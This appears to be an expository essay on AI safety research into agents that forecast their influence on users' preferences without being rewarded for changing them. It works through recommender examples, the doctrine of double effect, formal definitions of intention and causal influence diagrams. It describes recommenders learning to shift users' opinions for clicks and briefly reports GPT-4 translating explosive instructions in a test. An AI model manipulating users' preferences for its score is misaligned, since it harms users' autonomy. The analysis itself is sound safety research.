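# Agents that foresee their influence on human preferences without optimising for it

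## What it means to forecast an effect without giving it weight

An AI system that deals with people changes some of what they want and believe. A recommender system, which picks the next post or video for a user, shapes the user's tastes, and a chatbot can shift opinions during a conversation. A capable system can also forecast such changes. Researchers in AI safety have proposed designs in which the system keeps these forecasts but gives them no weight when it compares its options. A change in preferences then neither raises nor lowers the score of any action, so the system is indifferent to the change and has no reason to seek it. Philosophers make a related distinction between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it.

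These designs respond to a worry about systems that learn from results. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that such a system on social media "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", and a more predictable user is easier to supply with things to click. The system can learn to do this without being programmed to. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe two kinds of post that increase clicks. Designers want the posts that suit each user's interests, but not the polarising ones that turn the user into a more reliable clicker.

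### A model, a score and a choice

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. It can be pictured as having three parts. The first is a model of the world, which forecasts what will follow from each available action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes such models as accounts of how the world evolves and how actions influence outcomes, which make it possible to compare options before acting. The second part is a numerical score for each action. The third is the choice of the action with the best score.

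An agent's model usually forecasts far more than its score uses. For example, a delivery robot's model may predict the tracks its wheels will leave in fresh snow. If the score counts only parcels delivered and minutes taken, two equally fast routes for the same parcels score the same, whatever tracks they leave. The robot forecasts the tracks but gives them no weight. They would gain weight if the score included a term for tidy snow or, less obviously, if they made later deliveries faster.

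In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the subject, defines a reward as a number that rates the current state of the world. The return is the sum of rewards over time. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

In many trained systems, nobody can identify the three parts separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a chess program that searches explicitly through lines of play with a neural network that proposes a move immediately, using planning that is only implicit in what it has learned. For such a network, the score that matters is the one that training raised. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) similarly defines an incentive for a behaviour as present to the extent that the behaviour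 would increase performance, whether or not a given system learns to pursue it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) adds that an agent with the goal of influencing something needs both the ability and a motive to do so. Indifferent designs remove only the motive. A formal test for such motives uses diagrams of cause and effect.

### Cats and pandas

For example, suppose a recommender lines up five posts, which the user sees one at a time, leaving the site at the first one they do not click. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but that click changes their opinion of pandas, and they always click panda posts from then on. The recommender's model includes all of this, including the change of opinion.

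With five cat posts, the user reaches each post only after clicking all the earlier ones, so the expected number of clicks is 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. With five panda posts, the user either leaves at once or clicks all five, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. One cat post followed by four pandas gives 1.3. If the score is expected clicks, the agent shows five panda posts, accepting a lower chance of a first click in return for more clicks later. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a general feature of the method. A learning system often has to forgo immediate reward to obtain more later, and may favour an action because it makes later rewards possible. Here the panda posts do this by changing the user's opinion. The score has no term for opinions, so the change affects it only through clicks.

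We can instead keep the agent's model and change the score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* proposes a recommender whose reward is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, rather than the true click rate. Every panda post then counts at 0.4, however many the user has already clicked, and five of them score 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, about 0.66. Five cat posts still score 0.97, so the agent shows cats.

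In symbols, let C(*a*, *o*) be the clicks that a plan *a* would bring from a user with opinions *o*. Let *o*₀ stand for the user's opinions at the start and *o*ₐ for their opinions as they develop under the plan. Then

- the forecast is E[C(*a*, *o*ₐ)], which is 2.0 for five pandas;
- the score is E[C(*a*, *o*₀)], which is 0.66 for the same plan.

The model still predicts 2.0 clicks per user for the panda plan, but the agent does not rank plans by that figure. It therefore gets about one fewer click per user (0.97 instead of 2.0), a loss that a company dependent on clicks will notice.

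*Incentives for Responsiveness* warns that the click prediction, here the 0.4 for pandas, must not itself include the effect of changed opinions. It suggests a predictor that assumes independence between posts, or one that learns from data in which each user saw a single post. Single-post data work here, since they give 0.5 for cats and 0.4 for pandas, but they provide only one observation per user. Assuming independence is not enough by itself. Suppose the engineers fit such a predictor to logs of users who received five pandas in a row. The average user in those logs saw 2.6 panda posts and clicked 2.0 of them, so the predicted chance of a click is 0.77 and the panda plan scores about 2.4. The agent then chooses pandas again, although its score contains no explicit term for a changed opinion.

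### Four other designs that resemble it

Several other agents would also show this user cats and are easy to confuse with the indifferent one. The table gives each design's forecast of clicks for the panda plan, then the scores the design uses to choose a plan.

| Design | Forecast clicks, five pandas | Score, five pandas | Score, five cats | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the change | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.97 | cats |
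| Unable to forecast the change | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.97 | cats |
| Seeks the change | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | pandas |
| Penalises the change (3 clicks for each one it causes) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.97 | cats |
| Keeps opinions fixed (score is minus the chance of a changed opinion) | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0 | cats |

Four of the five behave identically, so a test that looked only at the posts shown could not tell them apart. Other circumstances can.

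The indifferent agent and the ignorant one respond differently to a better model. The ignorant agent ranks plans by its own forecast of clicks, which happens to be wrong. With more data, it will learn that pandas bring 2.0 clicks and become the agent that seeks the change. If the indifferent agent learns the same thing, its forecast changes but the score stays the same.

The penalising agent subtracts a penalty from a plan's score for each change of opinion. In this example, any penalty above roughly 2.6 clicks per change keeps it on cats. Below that, the extra clicks outweigh the penalty and the agent changes the user's opinion. Adding dog posts to the catalogue shows how this differs from indifference. The user clicks each dog post with probability 0.55, and the first click also changes their view on whether dogs belong in city flats, which has no effect on later clicks. Five dog posts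 score about 1.16 for the indifferent agent, so it shows them and changes the user's view as a side effect. With a penalty of 3 clicks, the same plan scores well below zero, and the penalising agent stays with cats. An indifferent agent therefore does not protect users' opinions. If every post in the catalogue changed the user's mind about something, the agent would still show posts and change the user's mind with each one.

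An agent that tries to keep opinions fixed goes further than the penalising agent, because it counts changes from any source, not only from its own influence. Suppose a friend of the user is about to win them over to pandas. This agent has a reason to choose posts that work against the friend, while the indifferent and penalising agents do not. If the friend succeeds, an indifferent agent that takes a fresh reading of opinions at the start of each session will show five pandas the next day and collect five clicks. It uses the new taste but had no reason to produce it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) likewise distinguish between an agent that does not intend to affect some part of the world, one that tries not to influence it, and one that tries to hold it constant.

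### The case for indifference in four premises

The argument for building agents of this kind has four premises, which the later sections test.

Useful agents need to forecast how people will react, so designers can't simply keep a recommender ignorant of its influence on users' preferences. A recommender has to forecast whether the user will click or leave, and a tutoring system has to forecast what a pupil will misunderstand. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the general point that good plans draw on knowledge of how the world works. It is hard to limit an agent's knowledge of people to the forecasts it needs. Logs of users' clicks also record how their clicking changes after a week of panda videos, and a model that fits the logs well will tend to learn both.

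Second, harmful changes of preference are hard to list and penalise. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are their likely example. Two of the reasons they give for why a reward may be hard to write apply closely to preferences. One is that there may be no defensible ranking of people's political views, or that it may be unethical to build one into a machine. The other is that even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. For the penalising recommender, someone had to decide that a change was worth 3 clicks, and would also have to decide whether a user who learns that pandas eat bamboo has undergone a change of the penalised sort. Leaving preferences out of the reward does not solve the problem, as the click-maximising agent shows.

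According to the third premise, most of the harm comes from searching for changes that raise the agent's score. There are countless ways to nudge a person's opinions, and few of them happen to raise clicks. An agent rewarded for such changes will find those few, whether or not they are good for the person. An indifferent agent also nudges, but its score does not reward turning the user into someone who clicks more. Whether that is enough to avoid harm depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A part of the world is stable if undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. If this is wrong,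 an agent can harm people even without an incentive to change their preferences.

The last premise is that designers can remove the agent's incentive to change preferences, and that it stays removed under stronger optimisation. If designers instead penalise each change they can measure, the agent gains from finding changes they can't measure, and a stronger search finds more of them. An indifferent agent gains nothing from such changes. In the toy example, there are 32 ways to fill five slots with cats and pandas, and five cats scores highest when the score is based on the user's original opinions. A faster computer or a longer search returns the same answer, because no plan gains from the user's new opinion. Outside the toy example, the premise is much harder to satisfy. The score has to stay free of changed opinions when engineers retrain the click predictor on last month's logs, and when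 the company runs twenty versions of the recommender side by side and keeps the one with the most actual clicks.

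## Intending an effect and merely foreseeing it

Lawyers and philosophers have long distinguished the effects a person acts to bring about from those the person merely expects. Jeremy Bentham named the two in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it helped lead them to act. They obliquely intend it if they thought it likely but the prospect did not motivate them.

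Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel shot at a stag, seeing that he was as likely to hit the king, he intended the king's death only obliquely. If he shot the king to rob the body, he intended the death directly, although only as a means. In these terms, the recommender that shows five panda posts to get later clicks directly intends the user's change of opinion. The indifferent recommender that shows dog posts, expecting them to change the user's view of dogs in city flats, intends that change at most obliquely.

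Elizabeth Anscombe would not have said that a person intends an effect they merely foresee. In *Intention* (1957), she describes a man who pumps water into the tank that supplies a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the water. He has nothing against the people inside and is just doing his usual job for the pay. Anscombe holds that he fills the tank intentionally but does not intentionally fill it with poisoned water. Duff (1990), in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, cites her among the philosophers who exclude side effects from what a person intends, even when those effects are certain to happen.

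### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

Moral philosophers use this distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version sets four conditions: the act itself must be good or at least neutral, the person must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

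The standard pair of cases comes from wartime bombing. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, excerpted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Michael Bratman describes a Terror Bomber who bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. A Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. The Strategic Bomber has worried about the deaths and concluded that the military gain outweighs them. On the common-sense view that Bratman sets out, only the Terror Bomber intends to kill the children.

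Strategic Bomber still counts their deaths against the raid, and for a less important plant he might have stayed at home. He therefore gives weight to an effect he does not intend, so not intending an effect is a weaker condition than indifference to it. But if he decided on the raid with the deaths included, and people intend what they decide on, then he intended the deaths. According to Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Bratman answers by denying that people intend everything they decide on.

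Bratman identifies an intention by its role in planning. An agent that intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about, rules out plans that conflict with it, and guides its efforts by checking whether they are succeeding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a similar list for readers in AI. Each of these criteria distinguishes the two bombers from each other, and a recommender that maximises clicks from an indifferent one.

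Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, while Strategic Bomber only needs to know about the plant. Suppose a recommender can choose between two panda pictures. The user clicks the first with probability 0.4, and clicking it makes them a fan. They click the second with probability 0.45, but it never makes them a fan. The click-maximiser picks the first because it searches for ways to change the user's taste. The indifferent recommender forecasts the same conversion but picks the second, which the user is more likely to click.

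Terror Bomber cannot also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, because the evacuation would conflict with its plan, but Strategic Bomber can. Similarly, the click-maximiser has a reason to hold back a popular news story that would make the user less interested in pandas, whereas the indifferent recommender shows the story if it has the highest predicted clicks.

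Terror Bomber would also change course to follow the children if they moved to another building, while the other bomber would not. Similarly, if a first panda post failed to convert the user, a click-maximiser would try another that might work better, but an indifferent recommender would make no effort to correct the failure.

Bratman wrote about people, who settle on a plan and stick to it because they cannot constantly reconsider everything. A recommender that recalculates every score before each post does not commit to a plan. The signs that such a system intends an effect are in how its choices would change if circumstances were different.

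### When the effect is inseparable from the means

A tutoring program might be given the task of getting a pupil to check her sources without being told. It scores 1 if she does so in her next essay and 0 otherwise. She knows how to check them, but she won't bother until she cares whether what she writes is true. The program argues with her and tells her about people ruined by false reports. After some weeks she values accuracy and checks her sources. Did the program intend to change her values, or only foresee the change?

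The program's score counts only checked sources. By Duff's test, an effect is intended if the action would have failed without it. This lesson would have succeeded if the pupil had somehow checked her sources without caring, so by that test the program did not intend to make her care. Jonathan Bennett argued similarly that Terror Bomber needs the children only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, credits Philippa Foot with posing this "problem of closeness". Foot imagined cave explorers who dynamite a man stuck in the only exit and say that they merely foresaw his death. *The Closeness Problem* (2021) attributes the difficulty to how finely people can describe their intentions. If the description is narrow enough, hardly anyone ever intends a harm. The claim that a program does not intend to change anyone's values would then be worthless,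 because it would be true of almost any program.

We could say that an agent intends whatever necessarily accompanies its means. The tutor would then intend the change of values, and the explorers would intend the death, but the rule would also count as intended the effects that the distinction was meant to exclude. If near-certainty counts as necessity, Strategic Bomber would intend to kill the children, and a recommender with accurate forecasts would intend almost everything it does to its users. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) considers a logic of intention defective if intending one thing entails intending everything that necessarily follows from it.

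Warren Quinn's account focuses on the victim's involvement rather than on the harm. Agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves people in something that serves its purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful. Terror Bomber and the tutor (if the new values harm the pupil) both count as direct agents, and Quinn asks for a larger benefit to justify what they do. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade also involves himself directly, so the doctrine no longer explains why he may do it. Quinn's distinction also doesn't help designers single out changes of taste, because a recommender involves every user in its pursuit of clicks, whether or not their tastes change.

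Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, restates double effect in terms of what accomplishes a plan. On this account, the pupil's new concern for accuracy accomplished the program's plan because it in fact got her sources checked, under whatever description the program aimed at it. The answer therefore depends on how events turn out, but designers want an answer before they release the system.

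Bratman's marks of intention offer another reply. The tutor searches for ways to make the pupil care and would try new arguments if the old ones failed, so it intends the change in her values even though its score doesn't measure them. This reply works only if the tutor represents her values in its plan. A program that had learned by trial and error which messages lead the pupil to check sources might have no such representation, yet it would affect her in the same way. I find no reply here without a serious drawback, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

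The tutor example also shows that an indifferent agent cannot do tasks that consist of changing what a person cares about. If the tutor's score were based on the values the pupil had at the start, the program would predict that every lesson would fail, and it would have no reason to choose one over another.

### Two formal definitions

Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people's judgements about intention also depend on approval, as they are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. With a formal definition, everyone would at least apply the same test. However, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on one and that a well-known textbook calls the attempt "the road to hell".

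Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the effect were guaranteed. Let *a* be the chosen action and *a*′ an alternative. E[U(*a*)] is the expected utility of *a*, the average score that the agent expects from it. E[U(*a*′; **Y** = **Y**ₐ)] is the expected utility of *a*′ when the variables in the set **Y** are given the values they would have had under *a*. The agent *intends to affect* a variable *O* if some set **Y** containing *O* meets two conditions:

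- E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*a*′; **Y** = **Y**ₐ)] for at least one alternative *a*′ under consideration;
- no smaller set drawn from **Y** satisfies the same inequality.

In words, once the effects in **Y** are guaranteed, some other action is at least as good, and every effect in **Y** is needed for this to be true. The definition uses a set because an agent can have several reasons for acting. For example, someone who plants a bomb to kill two people may still plant it if one of them is certain to die anyway. Requiring every effect to be needed excludes effects that make no difference to the agent.

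The agent *intends to bring about* a particular outcome *O* = *o* if it intends to affect *O*, if *o* can happen under *a*, and if

- E[U(*O* = *o*)] ≥ E[U(*O* = *o*\*)] for every outcome *o*\* that can happen under *a*.

That is, the agent intends the best of the outcomes that it thinks its action might have.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the idea of a guarantee but apply it only in some settings. A setting specifies all the chance facts outside the agent's control. For a single action, the agent *intentionally causes* the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if there is a set **Y** containing *O*, and a group of settings *W* containing *e*, such that

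- E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*a*′; **Y** = **Y**ₐ in *W* only)] for some alternative *a*′;
- no smaller set of variables or group of settings will do.

The agent intends an outcome in exactly those settings where guaranteeing that outcome would help remove the agent's reason for acting. The full definition compares policies, and each variable can have its own group of settings.

A small example illustrates the disagreement. It is adapted from one by Ward and colleagues in which a user falls asleep with the app running. A recommender chooses between one panda post and one cat post. With probability 0.9, the day is ordinary: the panda post gives the user a mild taste for pandas, which leads to 4 later clicks, and the cat post produces neither the taste nor any later clicks. With probability 0.1, a friend gives the user a passion for pandas, which leads to 10 later clicks whichever post appears. The panda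 post also convinces the user, falsely, that the local zoo is cruel, which has no effect on clicks. The recommender's utility is the number of later clicks, so the panda post has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and the cat post has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

If the user were guaranteed to acquire the taste that the panda post would have produced, the cat post would rise from 1.0 to 4.6, and the recommender would no longer have a reason to prefer the panda post. Under both definitions, the recommender's influence on the user's taste is therefore part of why it acts. Guaranteeing the false belief about the zoo would leave the cat post at 1.0, so that belief is not intended under either definition.

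The definitions differ on which taste the recommender intends. Under the panda post, the taste can be either mild or passionate. A passion brings 10 clicks and a mild taste only 4, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the recommender intends to bring about the passion, which only the friend can produce, and does not intend the mild taste that it produces itself. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender intentionally causes the mild taste on ordinary days, because guaranteeing that taste on those days alone is enough to raise the cat post to 4.6. A guarantee on the friend's days would add nothing.

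The newer definition gives the better answer here, because designers want to know what the system is doing to the user. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that "hopes" often fits better than "intends" when an action has uncertain results, so we can say that the recommender "hopes" for the passion.

If the score used the user's initial taste, guaranteeing a new taste would change nothing, and the recommender would not intend the new taste under either definition. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The same condition on the diagram applies to an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the score.

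Neither definition removes the closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a case in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

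In the tutor example, the change in the pupil's values counts as intended if the diagram has an arrow from "cares about accuracy" to "checks sources", and as a side effect if the lessons produce the caring and the checking separately. The first diagram is right for this pupil, since she checks sources because she cares about accuracy. But both definitions depend on the agent's own model, and a learned model may not contain a variable that matches what we mean by values. If designers remove the weight from a variable labelled "preferences", the agent may still gain by changing a neighbouring variable labelled "habits".

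Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, for systems whose score nobody knows. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

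The same test distinguishes the indifferent recommender from the penalising one in the earlier cat and panda example. If the user's view of dogs in city flats is guaranteed to stay the same, the penalising recommender switches from cats to dogs, which bring more clicks. This shows that it was showing cats in order to keep that view unchanged. The indifferent recommender shows dogs with or without the guarantee.

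The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test's criterion, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have changed what the model understood the text to be, or how it balanced helpfulness against harm. Telling a recommender that a user already loves pandas could likewise change more than one thing.

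### Blame for effects nobody intended

Whether an agent intended an effect is a separate question from whether it is to blame for it. Duff discusses a Mr Barrett, who blew a hole in a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. He did not act in order to kill them, and their survival would not have made the escape plan fail. But Duff holds him fully responsible for their deaths if he was certain that people would die.

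Duff sorts foreseen effects by how they bear on the decision. Some are the agent's reasons for acting. Others are reasons against acting, and a person who acts anyway has to answer for them. The rest are irrelevant, such as the marks someone leaves when crossing a snowy lawn, if nobody minds them. An indifferent recommender treats every change in its users' preferences as irrelevant. Its critics can grant that it intends none of these changes and still object that some are reasons against acting.

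Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame makes no reference to intention. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative *a*′, is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

where δ is how much more likely *a* makes the outcome (or zero if it makes it no more likely), *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less an agent can excuse itself by the cost of doing better. The overall degree is the highest over all alternatives.

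In the small example, the panda post makes the false belief about the zoo certain and the cat post rules it out, so δ is 1. If both posts have the same cost, the recommender's degree of blameworthiness for the false belief is 1, the maximum, even though it did not intend that effect. Its degree of blameworthiness for the mild taste, which it did intend, is 0.9 (if we count that taste as bad). If the cat post cost 2 units more and *N* were 10, these degrees would fall to 0.8 and 0.72.

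Broadly, the law calls people reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. An indifferent agent that forecasts a harm and proceeds resembles the reckless person, while an agent too poorly informed to forecast the harm is closer to the negligent one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. Similarly, if a company's logs contained evidence of how its recommender affected users, the company could not excuse those effects by having kept that evidence from the recommender.

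Duff holds that to be responsible is to be answerable, meaning open to a demand for reasons. It makes little sense to demand reasons from a recommender, but we can demand them from the people who set the weight on preference changes to zero. The doctrine of double effect does not easily excuse them, because it requires a proportionate reason for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that plausible versions also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Strategic Bomber weighed the deaths, but an indifferent agent cannot weigh the preference changes it foresees, so before release its designers have to weigh them for users they have never met.

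## A causal test for whether an agent uses an effect as a means

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention requires a finished system. Designers would rather find an unwanted motive earlier, when they have decided only what the system can do and which score they will train it to raise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose a test for that stage. It requires a graph showing which variables affect which others, and it can rule out a motive even if nobody knows the probabilities involved.

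### Drawing a decision as a graph

The graph is a causal influence diagram. A decision node stands for the agent's choice and a utility node for the score that training raises. Every other node stands for a fact about the world, such as a user's opinion. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second, and an arrow into the decision node means the agent observes that fact before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. Analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on a given score.

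*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of *Incentives for Responsiveness*, uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the students' test marks directly, because they can watch the recording again, and indirectly, because fewer of them come to class. The diagram therefore has arrows from the decision to attendance, from attendance to marks, and from the decision straight to marks.

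To calculate with the diagram, we give every node except the decision a formula that computes its value from the nodes that point to it and a chance term of its own. Suppose the average mark is 60, plus 6 if the lecture is online, plus 1 for every tenth of the class that attends. Suppose also that attendance is 80% without the recording and 50% with it. The average mark is then 68 offline and 71 online, so a lecturer who cares only about marks puts the lecture online.

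An intervention sets a node to a chosen value and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. If we see a full lecture hall, we can infer that the recording is probably not online. But if the university intervenes by making attendance compulsory, the hall is full whether or not the recording is online, so we can infer nothing about the recording.

A nested counterfactual uses the answer to one hypothetical question as an input to another. We first work out what attendance would have been without the recording, which is 80%. Then we work out what the marks would have been if the lecture were online but attendance were still 80%, which gives 60 + 6 + 8 = 74. The lecturer cannot bring about this combination, but the calculation isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through attendance. Going online adds 6 marks directly and loses 3 by lowering attendance.

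### The same choice with another choice's effect

The test for a motive applies this comparison to the agent's best choice. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that a variable *X* would take if the agent chose *d*. Let U(*a*, *X*(*d*)) be the utility if the agent chooses *a* but *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, for every optimal choice *a*, some alternative *d* gives

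- E[U(*a*, *X*(*d*))] ≠ E[U(*a*, *X*(*a*))],

where both averages take account of what the agent observed before choosing. The right-hand side is simply the expected utility of *a*. If swapping in another choice's effect on *X* changes that figure, the agent's influence on *X* matters to its score.

In the cat and panda example, the click-maximising recommender's best plan is five panda posts, which brings 2.0 clicks. Let *X* be the user's opinion of pandas and *d* the plan of five cat posts, which does not change that opinion. If the opinion stayed as it is under *d*, the five panda posts would bring only 0.66 clicks. The two figures differ, so this recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, and about 1.34 of its 2.0 clicks come from changing it.

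The penalising recommender, which loses 3 clicks for each change of opinion it causes, shows five cats and scores 0.97. If the user's opinion instead developed as it would have under the panda plan, the expected penalty would be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the score would fall to −0.23. Because the scores again differ, this recommender too has an incentive on the user's opinion, although it uses its influence to leave the opinion as it was.

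The condition requires only a difference, so effects that the agent would rather avoid also meet it. The lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance, because 74 differs from 71, but does not reduce attendance in order to raise marks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, which holds the effect fixed and changes the action, gives a different result. An offline lecture with the poor attendance of an online one would produce an average of 65, which is worse than 71, so the drop in attendance is not part of the lecturer's reason for going online. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier account of intention, also based on influence diagrams, is more selective than their own concept.

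A positive result therefore does not prove that the agent uses the effect as a means, because the effect may be an unwanted side effect that the agent tolerates, as the children's deaths are for Strategic Bomber. A negative result for every set of formulas is more informative, because it means that the agent is indifferent to its influence on the variable.

### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can be enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive on *X*. A diagram admits this incentive if and only if its arrows form a path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of formulas consistent with the arrows produces the incentive.

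One half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, *X* has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing *X*(*a*) with *X*(*d*) changes nothing. If no path leads from *X* to the utility, *X* can take any value without affecting the utility. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with a path from the decision through *X* to the utility, and show how to construct formulas under which the agent's influence on *X* matters.

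A path thus makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. If clicking on pandas left this user's taste unchanged, the arrow could stay in the diagram, but the two figures would be equal. The criterion also does not measure the incentive's strength, so a path worth 1.34 clicks looks the same as one worth a thousandth of a click.

An older concept, the *value of control*, is easy to confuse with an instrumental control incentive. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it, whether or not its actions can affect it. If the recommender could choose the user's original opinion, it could make the user a panda fan from the start, and five panda posts would bring 5 clicks instead of 2. The original opinion therefore has value of control, but the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it, because no arrow runs from its posts to that opinion.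 Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it had no way to cause the resignation.

*MONA* (2025), which studies agents that optimise only the current step, uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner can have control incentives on all later states and rewards. The agents it studies have these incentives only on the state and rewards of the current step.

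All such proofs assume that the causal graph is right. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it identifies an agent's incentives only after someone has supplied the graph. Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, so observing the system cannot always replace the graph. *Agent Incentives* notes that designers often know part of the graph because they made it. They wrote the score and know what goes into it, but they know much less about how a user's opinions, habits and clicks affect one another.

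### What an agent has reason to react to

Designers want a recommender to adapt to its users. The matching concept is the response incentive, which concerns influences on the agent's decision rather than the decision's effects. A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to another value would, in some circumstances, change what the agent chooses. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

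We can also use the diagram to test for a response incentive. We first delete each arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful information to the agent's other observations. If a path from the variable to the decision remains, the diagram admits a response incentive.

In the lecture example, the number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it in advance. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which the lecturer also knows, have no response incentive because they don't affect marks. Student illness does affect marks, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in advance. None of these has a control incentive, because putting a lecture online doesn't change them. Attendance has a control incentive, but no response incentive because it comes after the decision.

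The user's original opinions have a response incentive for the recommender. Suppose another user arrives with a 0.6 chance of clicking each panda post. Even if nothing changed that user's mind, five panda posts would score about 1.38 and five cat posts 0.97, so the recommender should show pandas. An indifferent recommender can therefore show different users different posts without having any reason to make one user more like another.

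Response incentives may be welcome or unwelcome. A system should respond when someone presses its shutdown button. Everitt and colleagues describe an unwelcome case, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, gender has no effect on grades, so the best predictor can ignore it. But race affects which school a student attended, and the school's quality affects grades. The best predictor therefore responds to race through the school, although race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive.

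### Scoring posts by the user's original opinions

In the recommender's diagram, the arrows run as follows:

- from the user's original opinions to the recommender's model of them, and from that model to the choice of posts;
- from the original opinions to the influenced opinions, meaning those the user holds after seeing posts;
- from the posts to the influenced opinions;
- from the posts to clicks;
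- from the influenced opinions to clicks.

The agent's utility is clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, which allows a control incentive over opinions. Carey and colleagues note that the incentive needs both links, and that designers can do little about the first because posts will influence people. Designers can change the second link, though, by giving the agent a different utility.

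Their redesign is the indifferent recommender from the cat and panda example, which scores posts by *predicted* clicks under the user's original opinions. An arrow from the model of original opinions to the score replaces the arrow from influenced opinions. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains, so the agent can still change the user's mind, but no path leads from that change to the score. Five cat posts score 0.97 whatever opinion of pandas the user forms. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which is its only reason to show posts the user likes. Influenced opinions still affect the real clicks, which the company may continue to count.

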